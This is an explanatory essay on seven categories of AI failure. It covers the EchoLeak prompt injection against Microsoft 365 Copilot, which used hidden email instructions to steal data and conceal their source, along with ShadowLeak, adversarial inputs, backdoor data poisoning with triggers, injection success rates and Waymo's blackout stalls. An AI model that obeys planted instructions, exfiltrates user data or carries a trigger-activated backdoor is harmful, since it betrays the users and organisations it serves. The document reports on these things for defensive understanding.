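# Seven ways an AI system can go wrong: hacking, fragility, poor development, incorrect learning, misuse, theft and illegality

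## Where the seven categories come from and what each one means

In 2022 the American technologist Davey Gibian published a list of seven ways an AI system can go wrong. Someone can hack, misuse or steal it. Its builders can develop it poorly. It can be fragile, it can learn the wrong thing, and making or using it can be illegal. Gibian had in mind organisations that build or buy AI, such as banks, hospitals and armies, and the failures they run into with their existing systems. Most of these failures have a counterpart in ordinary software, but they take a different form in AI because of how AI systems acquire their behaviour.

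### Programmed and learned systems

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. A programmer at a bank might write a rule that declines any loan applicant whose debts exceed 40 percent of their income. If the rule turns away too many good customers, the programmer finds the line and changes 40 to 45.

A learned system gets its behaviour from fitting a model to data or feedback. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. To build one for loans, developers collect records of past borrowers and note who repaid. In one of the simplest versions the model computes a score for each applicant,

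s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x is a fact about the applicant (income, debts, years in the job) and b and the weights w are the parameters. It then turns the score into a probability of default, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The developers also choose a training signal, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. A common one charges −log p for a borrower who defaulted and −log(1 − p) for one who repaid, so that a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. A computer adjusts the parameters until the total charge is as low as it can get it. Finally the developers test the result on loans they held back. They chose the data, the signal and the test, but nobody chose the weights.

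So when such a model turns down people it should have accepted, there may be no line of code to correct, because the code that fitted the model can be flawless. Changing one weight by hand shifts the scores of nearly all the other applicants too. Removing an unwanted input may not help either. *Hacking Artificial Intelligence* (Gibian, 2022) retells the story of a recruiting tool that Amazon trained on about ten years of résumés. By Gibian's account, the engineers had removed gender from the inputs, but the tool still marked down applicants who mentioned a women's sports team or had gone to a women's college.

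Gibian also tries to quantify the difficulty. A bug in ordinary software can be in the algorithm or its implementation. In a learned system, it can also be in the choice of model or the data. With n possible faults in each place, he counts n × n × n × n ways to fail; by the same reasoning, ordinary software has n × n. Ten faults in each place would give 10,000 combinations instead of 100. Nobody has measured n, so the calculation is better treated as an illustration than an estimate. His more practical point is that each attempted repair can take hours or days of retraining to test.

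The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar view, without calculations, in *AI RMF 1.0*, its voluntary risk management framework from 2023. An appendix lists what is new or worse about AI compared with traditional software. Training data may not represent the setting in which people use the system, or may become outdated. Developers also have trouble deciding what to test. The problem persists in larger models. How and why general-purpose models behave in certain ways is "often difficult to predict, even for developers", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Computer Weekly quoted.

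### Gibian's list and its scope

Rowman & Littlefield published Gibian's book in May 2022. The introduction begins in an office near San Francisco airport, where his colleagues at a start-up were looking for ways to fool AI. In 2019 one of them sat in front of a camera running a face recognition program, which drew a green box around his face and reported 98 percent confidence that he was a person. When he held a sheet of printed paper in front of his chest, leaving his face clear, the box disappeared. Some months later another engineer took Cryptolocker, well-known malicious software that a detector flagged with 100 percent confidence. He had a program alter the file repeatedly and keep the changes that lowered the detector's confidence, which fell to 15 percent within minutes. He told the team that the altered file would still do its damage, but he did not run it for them. Both accounts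 are Gibian's recollections, not published experiments. He says that some stories in the book are invented, but he vouches for the team's hacking because he "was there".

"Beyond just being hackable, AI is also fragile," Gibian continues, and he lists the remaining risks in very short sentences. The full list has eight items, but "fragile" and the sentence after it, "It can break", mean much the same thing, and combining them leaves seven. He calls the whole set "AI risks", by which he means the challenges of performance, compliance and security that come with putting AI to practical use. He leaves out artificial general intelligence, which he describes as AI that is autonomously smarter than humans, along with machine takeover and the rivalry of great powers over AI, partly because he thought such systems were still far away. The list does not depend on that forecast, because a bank's loan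 model can fail in any of the seven ways however close those systems are.

Gibian worked on AI for the US government as a White House Presidential Innovation Fellow before he co-founded CalypsoAI, which set out to make AI systems secure and explainable. The U.S. Department of Defense's official biography, *David Gibian*, now lists him as a deputy chief digital and AI officer at the Department of War. In a 2019 interview, Information Age's *In AI we trust but we shouldn't*, he complained that the data scientists who build most AI applications "very rarely have a traditional cyber background". He recalls that when he brought up risk with chief executives and generals, they would ask whether he meant robot overlords. He wrote the book in non-technical language for the managers of data scientists.

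The list reflects this background. Gibian had founded a company that sold protection against the risks he describes, which gave him a reason to present them as new and neglected. He calls them unique to AI, but a page later he writes that AI "is not unique from any other technology" and compares it to bridge building. The second remark seems more accurate for the categories, since bridges also suffer from bad construction, sabotage and loads that nobody planned for. The book also covers the categories unevenly. Five of its twelve chapters describe kinds of attack, while the theft of models gets part of one chapter.

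The introduction lists the seven categories without defining them, which makes the list harder to use. Later chapters, which end with a proposal for managing the risks, partly explain the categories but do not keep them separate. For example, one chapter on biased data covers driverless cars that could not cope with road works, lending models that break the law, and a tool for predicting reoffending that, in Gibian's words, "learned incorrectly" from skewed police records. On his list, these would be fragility, illegality and incorrect learning.

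### Harm, risk, safety and security

Harm is a bad effect on people, organisations, society or the environment. NIST, following international standards, defines risk as a combination of how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be. Safety, in the narrow sense, is protection from accidents. Security is protection from adversaries, people who set out to make a system fail or to take something from it.

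Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference between safety and security with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text. If noise garbles the text, the checksum no longer matches and the receiver notices. But an eavesdropper who rewrites the message can compute a new checksum to match. To detect that change, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key, even though the damage to the message may be identical in both cases.

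Usage varies, however. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety matter, as Lin and colleagues note. NIST calls a system safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment, regardless of the cause. There is some sense in this, because an attack can produce the same behaviour that safety work tries to prevent, as Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. The narrow senses are more useful for sorting failures by cause. Under them, hackability and theft are security problems, while fragility, poor development and incorrect learning are safety problems. Misuse falls somewhere between the two, and Lin and colleagues also place it there. Illegality is separate, since a model can be both safe and secure and still break the law.

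### Seven definitions and one loan model

Sorting real events takes sharper definitions than Gibian's introduction offers. These are working definitions, each with the question that identifies the category:

| Category | Working definition | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Hackability | An adversary can make the system do what the adversary wants, through its inputs, its training data or its components | Is there an adversary? |
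| Fragility | With no adversary present, the system fails when conditions differ from those its builders prepared it for | Did conditions change? |
| Poor development | The builders made avoidable mistakes in data, design, testing or release | Did the builders fall short? |
| Incorrect learning | Training ran as planned, but the system acquired a rule or goal other than the intended one | Did training teach the wrong thing? |
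| Misuse | The system does what its builders made it to do, but for a harmful purpose or outside its proper purpose | Who used it, and for what? |
| Theft | Someone takes or copies the model, its parameters or its abilities without permission | Did someone copy it? |
| Illegality | Making or using the system breaks a law, however well it performs | Did anyone break a law? |

Suppose that a bank trains a model on ten years of its own loans and lets it approve or decline new applications.

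A model is hackable if someone can deliberately alter an input so that the model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial input. For example, a dishonest broker might submit trial loan applications with small changes to learn which harmless-looking details tip the answer to yes, such as one job title instead of another with the same meaning. The broker then coaches clients whom the model would otherwise decline. This trick depends on what this particular model has learned, whereas a lie about income would fool a human loan officer just as well.

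Now suppose there is no broker, but interest rates rise sharply after a decade of low rates. Households that look safe by the old records begin to miss payments, and the model keeps approving others like them. This failure is an example of fragility. Statisticians call it a distribution shift when the data a system receives in use differs from the data it learned from, or drift when the difference builds up over time. Gibian recommends stress tests, in which developers try the model on conditions outside its training data, and finds that a surprising number of teams leave them out.

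A bank that skips such tests has arguably also developed its model poorly. Other examples of poor development are recording defaulted loans as repaid and releasing the model without comparing its error rates across groups of customers. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the lender Earnest had not tested its lending models for unequal effects on different groups and had trained them on arbitrary decisions by its own staff. Earnest settled, so these remain allegations.

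Incorrect learning is harder to pin down. Suppose a bank's developers clean their data and test with care. They train the model to predict whether a borrower keeps up payments in the first year, rather than wait ten years for the loans to run their course. The model comes to favour borrowers who pay promptly at first and default in the third year. It scores well in training and on the loans the developers held back, because both use the first-year measure, but it predicts early repayment when the bank wanted it to predict repayment over the whole loan. A fair way to separate this from poor development is to ask whether a competent team would have foreseen the problem without the benefit of hindsight, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree about that.

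A model that works perfectly can still be misused, either for a harmful purpose or for one it wasn't designed for. The bank's sales staff might use the model's scores to find people in financial trouble and sell them loans with ruinous fees. The personnel department might use the model to screen job applicants without meaning any harm, but the developers built and tested it to predict repayment, and it may be worthless for predicting who will do a job well. NIST calls this second kind of misuse off-label use, a term borrowed from medicine.

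Theft could involve a departing employee copying the file of parameters. A competitor without the file could use model extraction, which means submitting thousands of made-up applications, recording the answers and training another model to reproduce them. The bank's own model would keep working exactly as before, so its performance would not reveal the theft.

Whether an AI system is illegal depends on the law as much as on the model. US lenders may not discriminate by race, and leaving race out of a model's inputs does not guarantee compliance, because other inputs can stand in for it. Earnest's model used the average default rate of former students at an applicant's school. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white applicants, in breach of state and federal law. Lawyers use the term "disparate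 impact" when a policy that is neutral on its face harms one group more than others without a legitimate business reason.

In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, removed the provisions that supported liability for disparate impact, effective July 21, as the law firm Orrick reported in *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). On October 29 two civil rights and community groups sued in federal court in Massachusetts to undo the change, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing the groups. The bank's loan model could therefore have broken the federal credit rule on July 20 and complied with it the next day without any change to the model,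 though it might still break state law on both days.

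## Hackability: the prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an AI security start-up, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal a company's internal data by sending one of its employees an email. The employee did not have to click on anything. The flaw, which Aim called EchoLeak, was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, which draws on a user's emails and files.

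*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports Aim co-founder Adir Gruss's description of the attack. An attacker sends a harmless-looking email with hidden instructions for Copilot. Copilot, which scans the user's mail in the background, reads the email, follows the instructions and collects sensitive material from internal files. It also hides where the instructions came from, so the user can't trace what happened. In the researchers' controlled tests, Copilot then put the material into an outgoing request that an attacker could observe, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

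Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw, which Gruss considered very slow. A first fix in April fell short, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May. Aim published its findings on June 11. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft said that the flaw had not affected any of them. The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes a June 14 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which listed no exploitation. This is only partly reassuring, because an attack that hides its source from the victim is hard for the victim to report, and outsiders cannot search Microsoft's logs.

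Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5 (high). Both assessments describe an easy attack over a network that needs no password and no action by the user, and that exposes confidential data. Microsoft also judged that the damage could spread beyond the faulty component and that an attacker might alter some data. The database's analysts disagreed on both points. Microsoft's first judgement seems the better one for an assistant like Copilot, which is designed to reach into other programs.

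Aim presented EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions on a user's behalf. But the programmer Simon Willison, who writes about such attacks, called the method an extended variant of data thefts already seen "in a dozen different products". Willison (2025) lists three conditions that together produce the flaw: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker controls, and a way to send information out.

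### Why Copilot followed the email's instructions

EchoLeak is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Researchers call the injection indirect when the text arrives through an outside source such as an email or a web page.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes the model's input as one undifferentiated sequence of tokens, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to distrust the text between them. But the markers are also tokens, and the training only makes the model less likely to obey the email. Gruss compares such an agent to a person who follows every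 instruction he reads.

Older software had a similar problem. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms that expected a name or an address, and badly written programs ran them. Microsoft put EchoLeak in the same broad class of weakness, injection. Programmers can reliably prevent the database attack by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. This remedy is hard to apply to an AI model, because the model has to interpret an email to summarise it, and instructions are written in the same language as everything else.

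Other assistants have failed the same way. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, an attack in which researchers sent a crafted email to an account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. The tool found private data in the inbox and sent it to an outside address, and the researchers reported success in all of their repeated tests. The tool sent the data from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its own network might not have noticed.

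Some attacks on AI products exploit ordinary software bugs. In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, because the Claude extension did not check whether a click came from a person. A programmer can add that check, but no such fix can make Copilot's model separate instructions from data. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) groups the Claude attack with three others from July as examples of one flaw. Their consequences are similar, but the Claude attack has a different cause.

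### An adversary compared with bad luck

Companies receive garbled and misdirected emails all the time without losing their files. But a learned system that handles accidental errors well can still fail when an attacker chooses the input. A small calculation gives a rough sense of how much worse a chosen input can be than an accidental one.

Suppose a classifier adds up weighted inputs, as the loan model does, but has 10,000 of them, such as the brightness of each pixel in a small picture. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and each input may change by at most 0.02, too little for a person to notice.

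An adversary who knows the signs of the weights raises every input with a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 to the score, so all 10,000 changes together raise it by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.0.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical size of a sum of n independent steps grows with the square root of n, so the score moves by about √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02. The adversary moves it a hundred times as far with changes of the same size.

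The formula that turns a score into a probability converts a score of −1 to 27 percent and a score of +1 to 73 percent. The adversary can therefore reverse the verdict, while the random changes shift the probability by less than half a percentage point. Developers who tested this model by adding random noise would correctly conclude that noise hardly affects it, but they would learn almost nothing about how it performs under attack.

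The advantage equals the square root of the number of inputs. It would be a factor of five for a loan model with 25 inputs, and a factor of a thousand for a picture with a million pixels. The attacker has to find the signs, but trial and error can reveal them, as with the malicious file that Gibian's colleague kept altering until the detector's confidence fell. Large neural networks aren't simple sums, though many behave roughly like one when the changes are small. An attacker can't change a word by 0.02, so with text the attacker searches for wording that works, and the advantage still comes from choosing the input.

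### Do attacks exploit bugs or real patterns?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that a model with this weakness can still have learned something real about its data. It attributes the success of adversarial inputs to "non-robust features", which are patterns that do predict the right answer but that small changes can reverse.

Let the right answer y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be a feature computed from the input x. The feature is predictive if y × f(x) is positive on average. A predictive feature is brittle if an adversary can stop that average from being positive by making a small change to each x.

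Suppose, for example, that each input to the 10,000-input classifier contains a faint trace of the right answer. Inputs with positive weights average +0.01 when the answer is yes and −0.01 when it is no, and inputs with negative weights do the reverse. Random noise of about 0.1 hides the trace in any single input. But together the traces produce a score of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0 for yes and −1.0 for no, while the noise shifts the score by only about 0.1. The model is almost never wrong, and everything it has learned is true. Yet an adversary can move the score from 1.0 to −1.0 by changing each input by 0.02, a fifth of the noise. Removing the brittle inputs to stop the attack would leave the model nothing to predict with, because every input is brittle.

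Real data is less extreme, but Ilyas and colleagues found the same pattern in standard image collections. In one experiment they altered pictures slightly so that a model misread them, then labelled each picture with the model's wrong answer. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled. As *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts, new models trained only on these pictures still did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have carried real information. In another experiment the researchers removed the brittle features from the training data. Models trained on what remained were harder to fool but less accurate. The theory also explains why an input made to fool one model often fools another, since both have learned from the same patterns.

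One objection is that the theory does not cover every attack. Nakkiran titled a reply from the same year *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of trained weights. A second objection is to the claim that people cannot make sense of the brittle patterns. *Deeper Riddle of Induction* discusses experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image and did well above chance on most of the images tested.

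The first objection is compatible with the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, which show that brittle patterns can carry real information but not that every attack depends on them. Both explanations are probably right about some attacks. The difference matters to developers because retraining may remove a blind spot in one set of weights, but a brittle pattern will come back as long as the data contains it and training rewards only accuracy. In that case, the model is hackable because of what it learned, even if its developers made no mistakes.

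These experiments used image classifiers, so they apply to Copilot only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close. Developers train assistants to follow instructions because users want that, and prompt injection exploits the same ability.

### Poisoned training data

An adversary can also attack a model before anyone uses it, by planting material in its training data. Adversaries often use this technique, called data poisoning, to create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. Ordinary tests are therefore likely to miss the problem.

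Language models learn from enormous amounts of public web text, and researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of it to poison a model. Large models would then be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

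The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish. The researchers then gave the finished models 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the resulting text, a standard measure of how improbable text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded.

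The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. An earlier study had assumed 0.1 percent, which at this scale would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length.

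The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study undermines the idea that a large volume of data will dilute the poison, but it does not show that someone could poison a commercial assistant this way. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an agent steal files might need many more poisoned documents. The largest model tested was small by the standards of leading laboratories. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from the first round of training would survive the later rounds, and in a separate experiment, more training on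 clean text slowly weakened one. Defenders also have an advantage because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a method.

Attackers can also tamper with the components people attach to a model. In the first half of 2026, the security company ESET found thousands of malicious AI tools in open repositories and tens of thousands of suspicious ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories*. When a user installs a malicious tool, the attacker gains access without having to poison the training data.

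### How often prompt injection succeeds

How vulnerable an AI agent is to prompt injection depends on the model, its task and, above all, how many attempts the attacker gets. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition with money prizes that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, an assistant was checking a user's inbox for urgent messages, and the attacker had to make it mark an email about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

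About 3 percent of attack attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over repeated attempts, at least one attack worked in 13 of 37 scenarios against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between the success rate and scores on a hard science test was weak and not statistically significant, and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more than capability.

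Attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks that succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers think the strongest attacks exploit something basic about how models follow instructions.

These rates overstate the danger in one respect. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker usually would not. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But an agent may read thousands of outside messages a day, so even attacks that succeed half a percent of the time could do damage.

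Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, show the effect of repeated attempts more directly. VentureBeat took the figures from the model's February 2026 system card, a report on its testing. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

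If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, an attacker's overall chance would pass 78.6 percent after about eight attempts. Reaching that rate against the model took many more attempts, so some situations must be far harder to attack than others. A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do, and a published rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

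Models have improved since then, and these rates probably overstate how often the best current ones fail. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition, which produced a set of attacks that broke most models in nearly every test within ten tries. Anthropic describes its more recent Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model up to that point on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated its competition through August 2026 and then opened a three-week bug bounty, which offered prizes for finding flaws in agents in the form that customers use.

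### Criminal use in 2026

Criminals have taken an interest in prompt injection, although there is more evidence of attempts and preparation than of victims. Google's security teams searched a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Many apparent injections were harmless examples in research papers and articles about prompt injection. Most of the rest looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners, and few used the advanced methods in published research. Malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. The scan left out social media, so it could have missed many injections.

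By the summer there were clearer signs of a profit motive. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Proofpoint, another security company, found prompt injection tools advertised on closed criminal forums. Cybersecurity Dive reports that $150 a month buys instructions that can be hidden in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. Proofpoint takes the advertisements to mean that attackers are preparing new techniques, according to *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026). An advertisement doesn't prove that a tool works, and Zscaler and Proofpoint both sell security products. But a subscription price suggests that sellers expect customers who could not devise an attack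 themselves.

### What patches can and cannot fix

Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak stopped the attack Aim found, but the company has since published records of at least two more Copilot flaws that could disclose information, *CVE-2026-42824* and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. It placed both in the same broad injection family and had already dealt with them on its servers.

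Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, expect this pattern to continue. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) examined generative AI systems component by component in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* and identified 31 classes of vulnerability. They concluded that many are only partially patchable, because they arise from the data, the model's design and the training goals, and so can persist from one version to the next. Google's engineers have reached a similar view of prompt injection. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem that "you 'solve' and move on".

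Alhajjar and colleagues consider training data the greatest overall risk, ahead of the inputs that a model receives in use. The argument is that every product built on a poisoned model inherits its weakness. But the practical evidence of risk is stronger for inputs. Researchers have repeatedly stolen data from working products through prompt injection, whereas Souly and colleagues did not carry out a complete poisoning attack. An organisation that buys an assistant also has little control over how its supplier trained it, and much more over what the assistant may read and do.

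RAND advises treating such weaknesses as permanent risks and limiting the damage through the design of the surrounding system, restrictions on use, and monitoring. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering it. Removing any one of Willison's three conditions blocks this kind of theft, so they are a good place to start. A company could, for example, stop its assistant from contacting outside servers while it is reading mail from strangers. The assistant might still follow a planted instruction, but it could not send the files out. The restriction would also prevent it from looking things up online while answering an email.

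## Fragility: Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had hundreds of driverless taxis on the streets that day, and by evening many of them had stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes. Unlike in the Copilot case, no adversary was involved. Hundreds of cars had simultaneously met a condition that they rarely encounter.

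Three days later, Waymo published an explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it should proceed, and waits for the answer. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog left some cars standing in already congested streets.

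Waymo released more figures in January at the request of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the taxi service. Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of the stops, the car then drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, of which SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counted at least 63. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with causes other than dark signals, such as congestion. Even if all the stops had been at dark signals, fewer than a quarter of the 7,000 crossings would have involved a stop.

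The stops still disrupted emergency services. The city's transport agency, writing also for the fire, police and emergency departments, identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

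The two accounts differ about when the trouble began. Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals until about 5 p.m., and it suspended the service at 5:55. But firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it, and dispatchers began calling the hotline around 3. Both accounts could be right if the early problems had nothing to do with dark signals. If so, the backlog explains only part of what went wrong that day.

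### How the requests piled up

A single car that waits briefly for a person to check an intersection does little harm. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. On December 20, hundreds of cars depended on the same staff at once. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The company declined to tell the hearing its ratio of assistants to cars, so the following numbers are invented.

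Suppose 800 cars share a staff who can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day each car sends a request every 80 minutes, or 10 a minute across the fleet, and the staff answer promptly. During a power cut, each car sends a request after every 20 minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, that would make 40 requests a minute, twice what the staff can answer. Cars therefore queue until so many are standing still that new requests fall to 20 a minute. At that point 400 cars are driving and 400 are waiting, and each wait lasts 400 / 20 = 20 minutes.

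In this example, requests can double from 10 to 20 a minute with little delay, but any further increase lengthens the wait. This fits Waymo's description of a fleet that coped for several hours and then bogged down. The calculation leaves out a further problem on real streets, where stopped cars slow the traffic, which makes other cars more likely to stop.

Waymo has since tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, a Waymo product director said in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the example, either halving the requests or doubling the staff would clear the queue, and city supervisors wanted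 something closer to the second. Fewer requests also mean fewer human checks. How much that matters depends on how often staff used to tell a car not to go, and Waymo's filing doesn't give that figure.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They must also report how often their vehicles become immobilised. The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. These rules should help an ambulance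 crew that finds a car in its way, but they do less to prevent a backlog.

San Francisco had asked for emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet and that city agencies can test in joint exercises. The CPUC has not gone that far. In August its staff approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the staff replied in the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that safe driving was the DMV's responsibility. The staff did ask Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and accepted its answer. Commissioner Baker's draft *Track 1A Decision* (2026) covers exemptions, permits and airports but not emergency planning.

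### Why a good average can hide a rare failure

At the March hearing, Waymo also reported that its cars in San Francisco have 88 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers do. Even if this average is correct, it is weak evidence of how the cars perform in a blackout.

Suppose that a system makes an error on 0.1 percent of ordinary inputs and on 40 percent of some rare kind of input. If r is the share of rare inputs, the total error rate is

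E = (1 − r) × 0.001 + r × 0.4.

On a normal day, one input in a thousand is rare, so r = 0.001 and E is about 0.0014, or 0.14 percent. If an event raises the share of rare inputs to 20 percent, the ordinary inputs contribute 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 and the rare ones 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so E is about 0.081, or 8.1 percent. The error rate rises almost sixtyfold even though the model hasn't changed.

Before the event, the developers have little reason to worry. If they test the system on 1,000 typical inputs, there is a 37 percent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that the test contains no rare inputs. Even a much larger test makes the problem look small, because eliminating every error on rare inputs would only lower the overall error rate from 0.14 to 0.10 percent. A team with a long list of faults might reasonably work on something else first. To see the problem, they need to measure the error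 rate on rare inputs alone, which means collecting such inputs on purpose.

The calculation also treats errors as independent of each other. A thousand errors in one evening are harder to handle than a thousand spread over a year, particularly when the system relies on people to deal with them.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians describe what a model has to learn as a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of meeting an input x together with an outcome y. It can be split into two factors,

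P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x),

where P(x) describes how common each input is and P(y | x) describes how likely each outcome is for a given input. Either factor can change.

The power cut mostly caused a covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. The right way to cross at a dark signal was the same on December 20 as on any other day, but there were far more dark signals. A covariate shift would not affect a perfect model's accuracy on any given input, but real models tend to perform worst on inputs that were rare in their training data, so they make more errors when those inputs become common.

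A concept shift is a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. The rise in interest rates that made the loan model fail was an example, because what the model had learned about the old loans is not true of the new ones.

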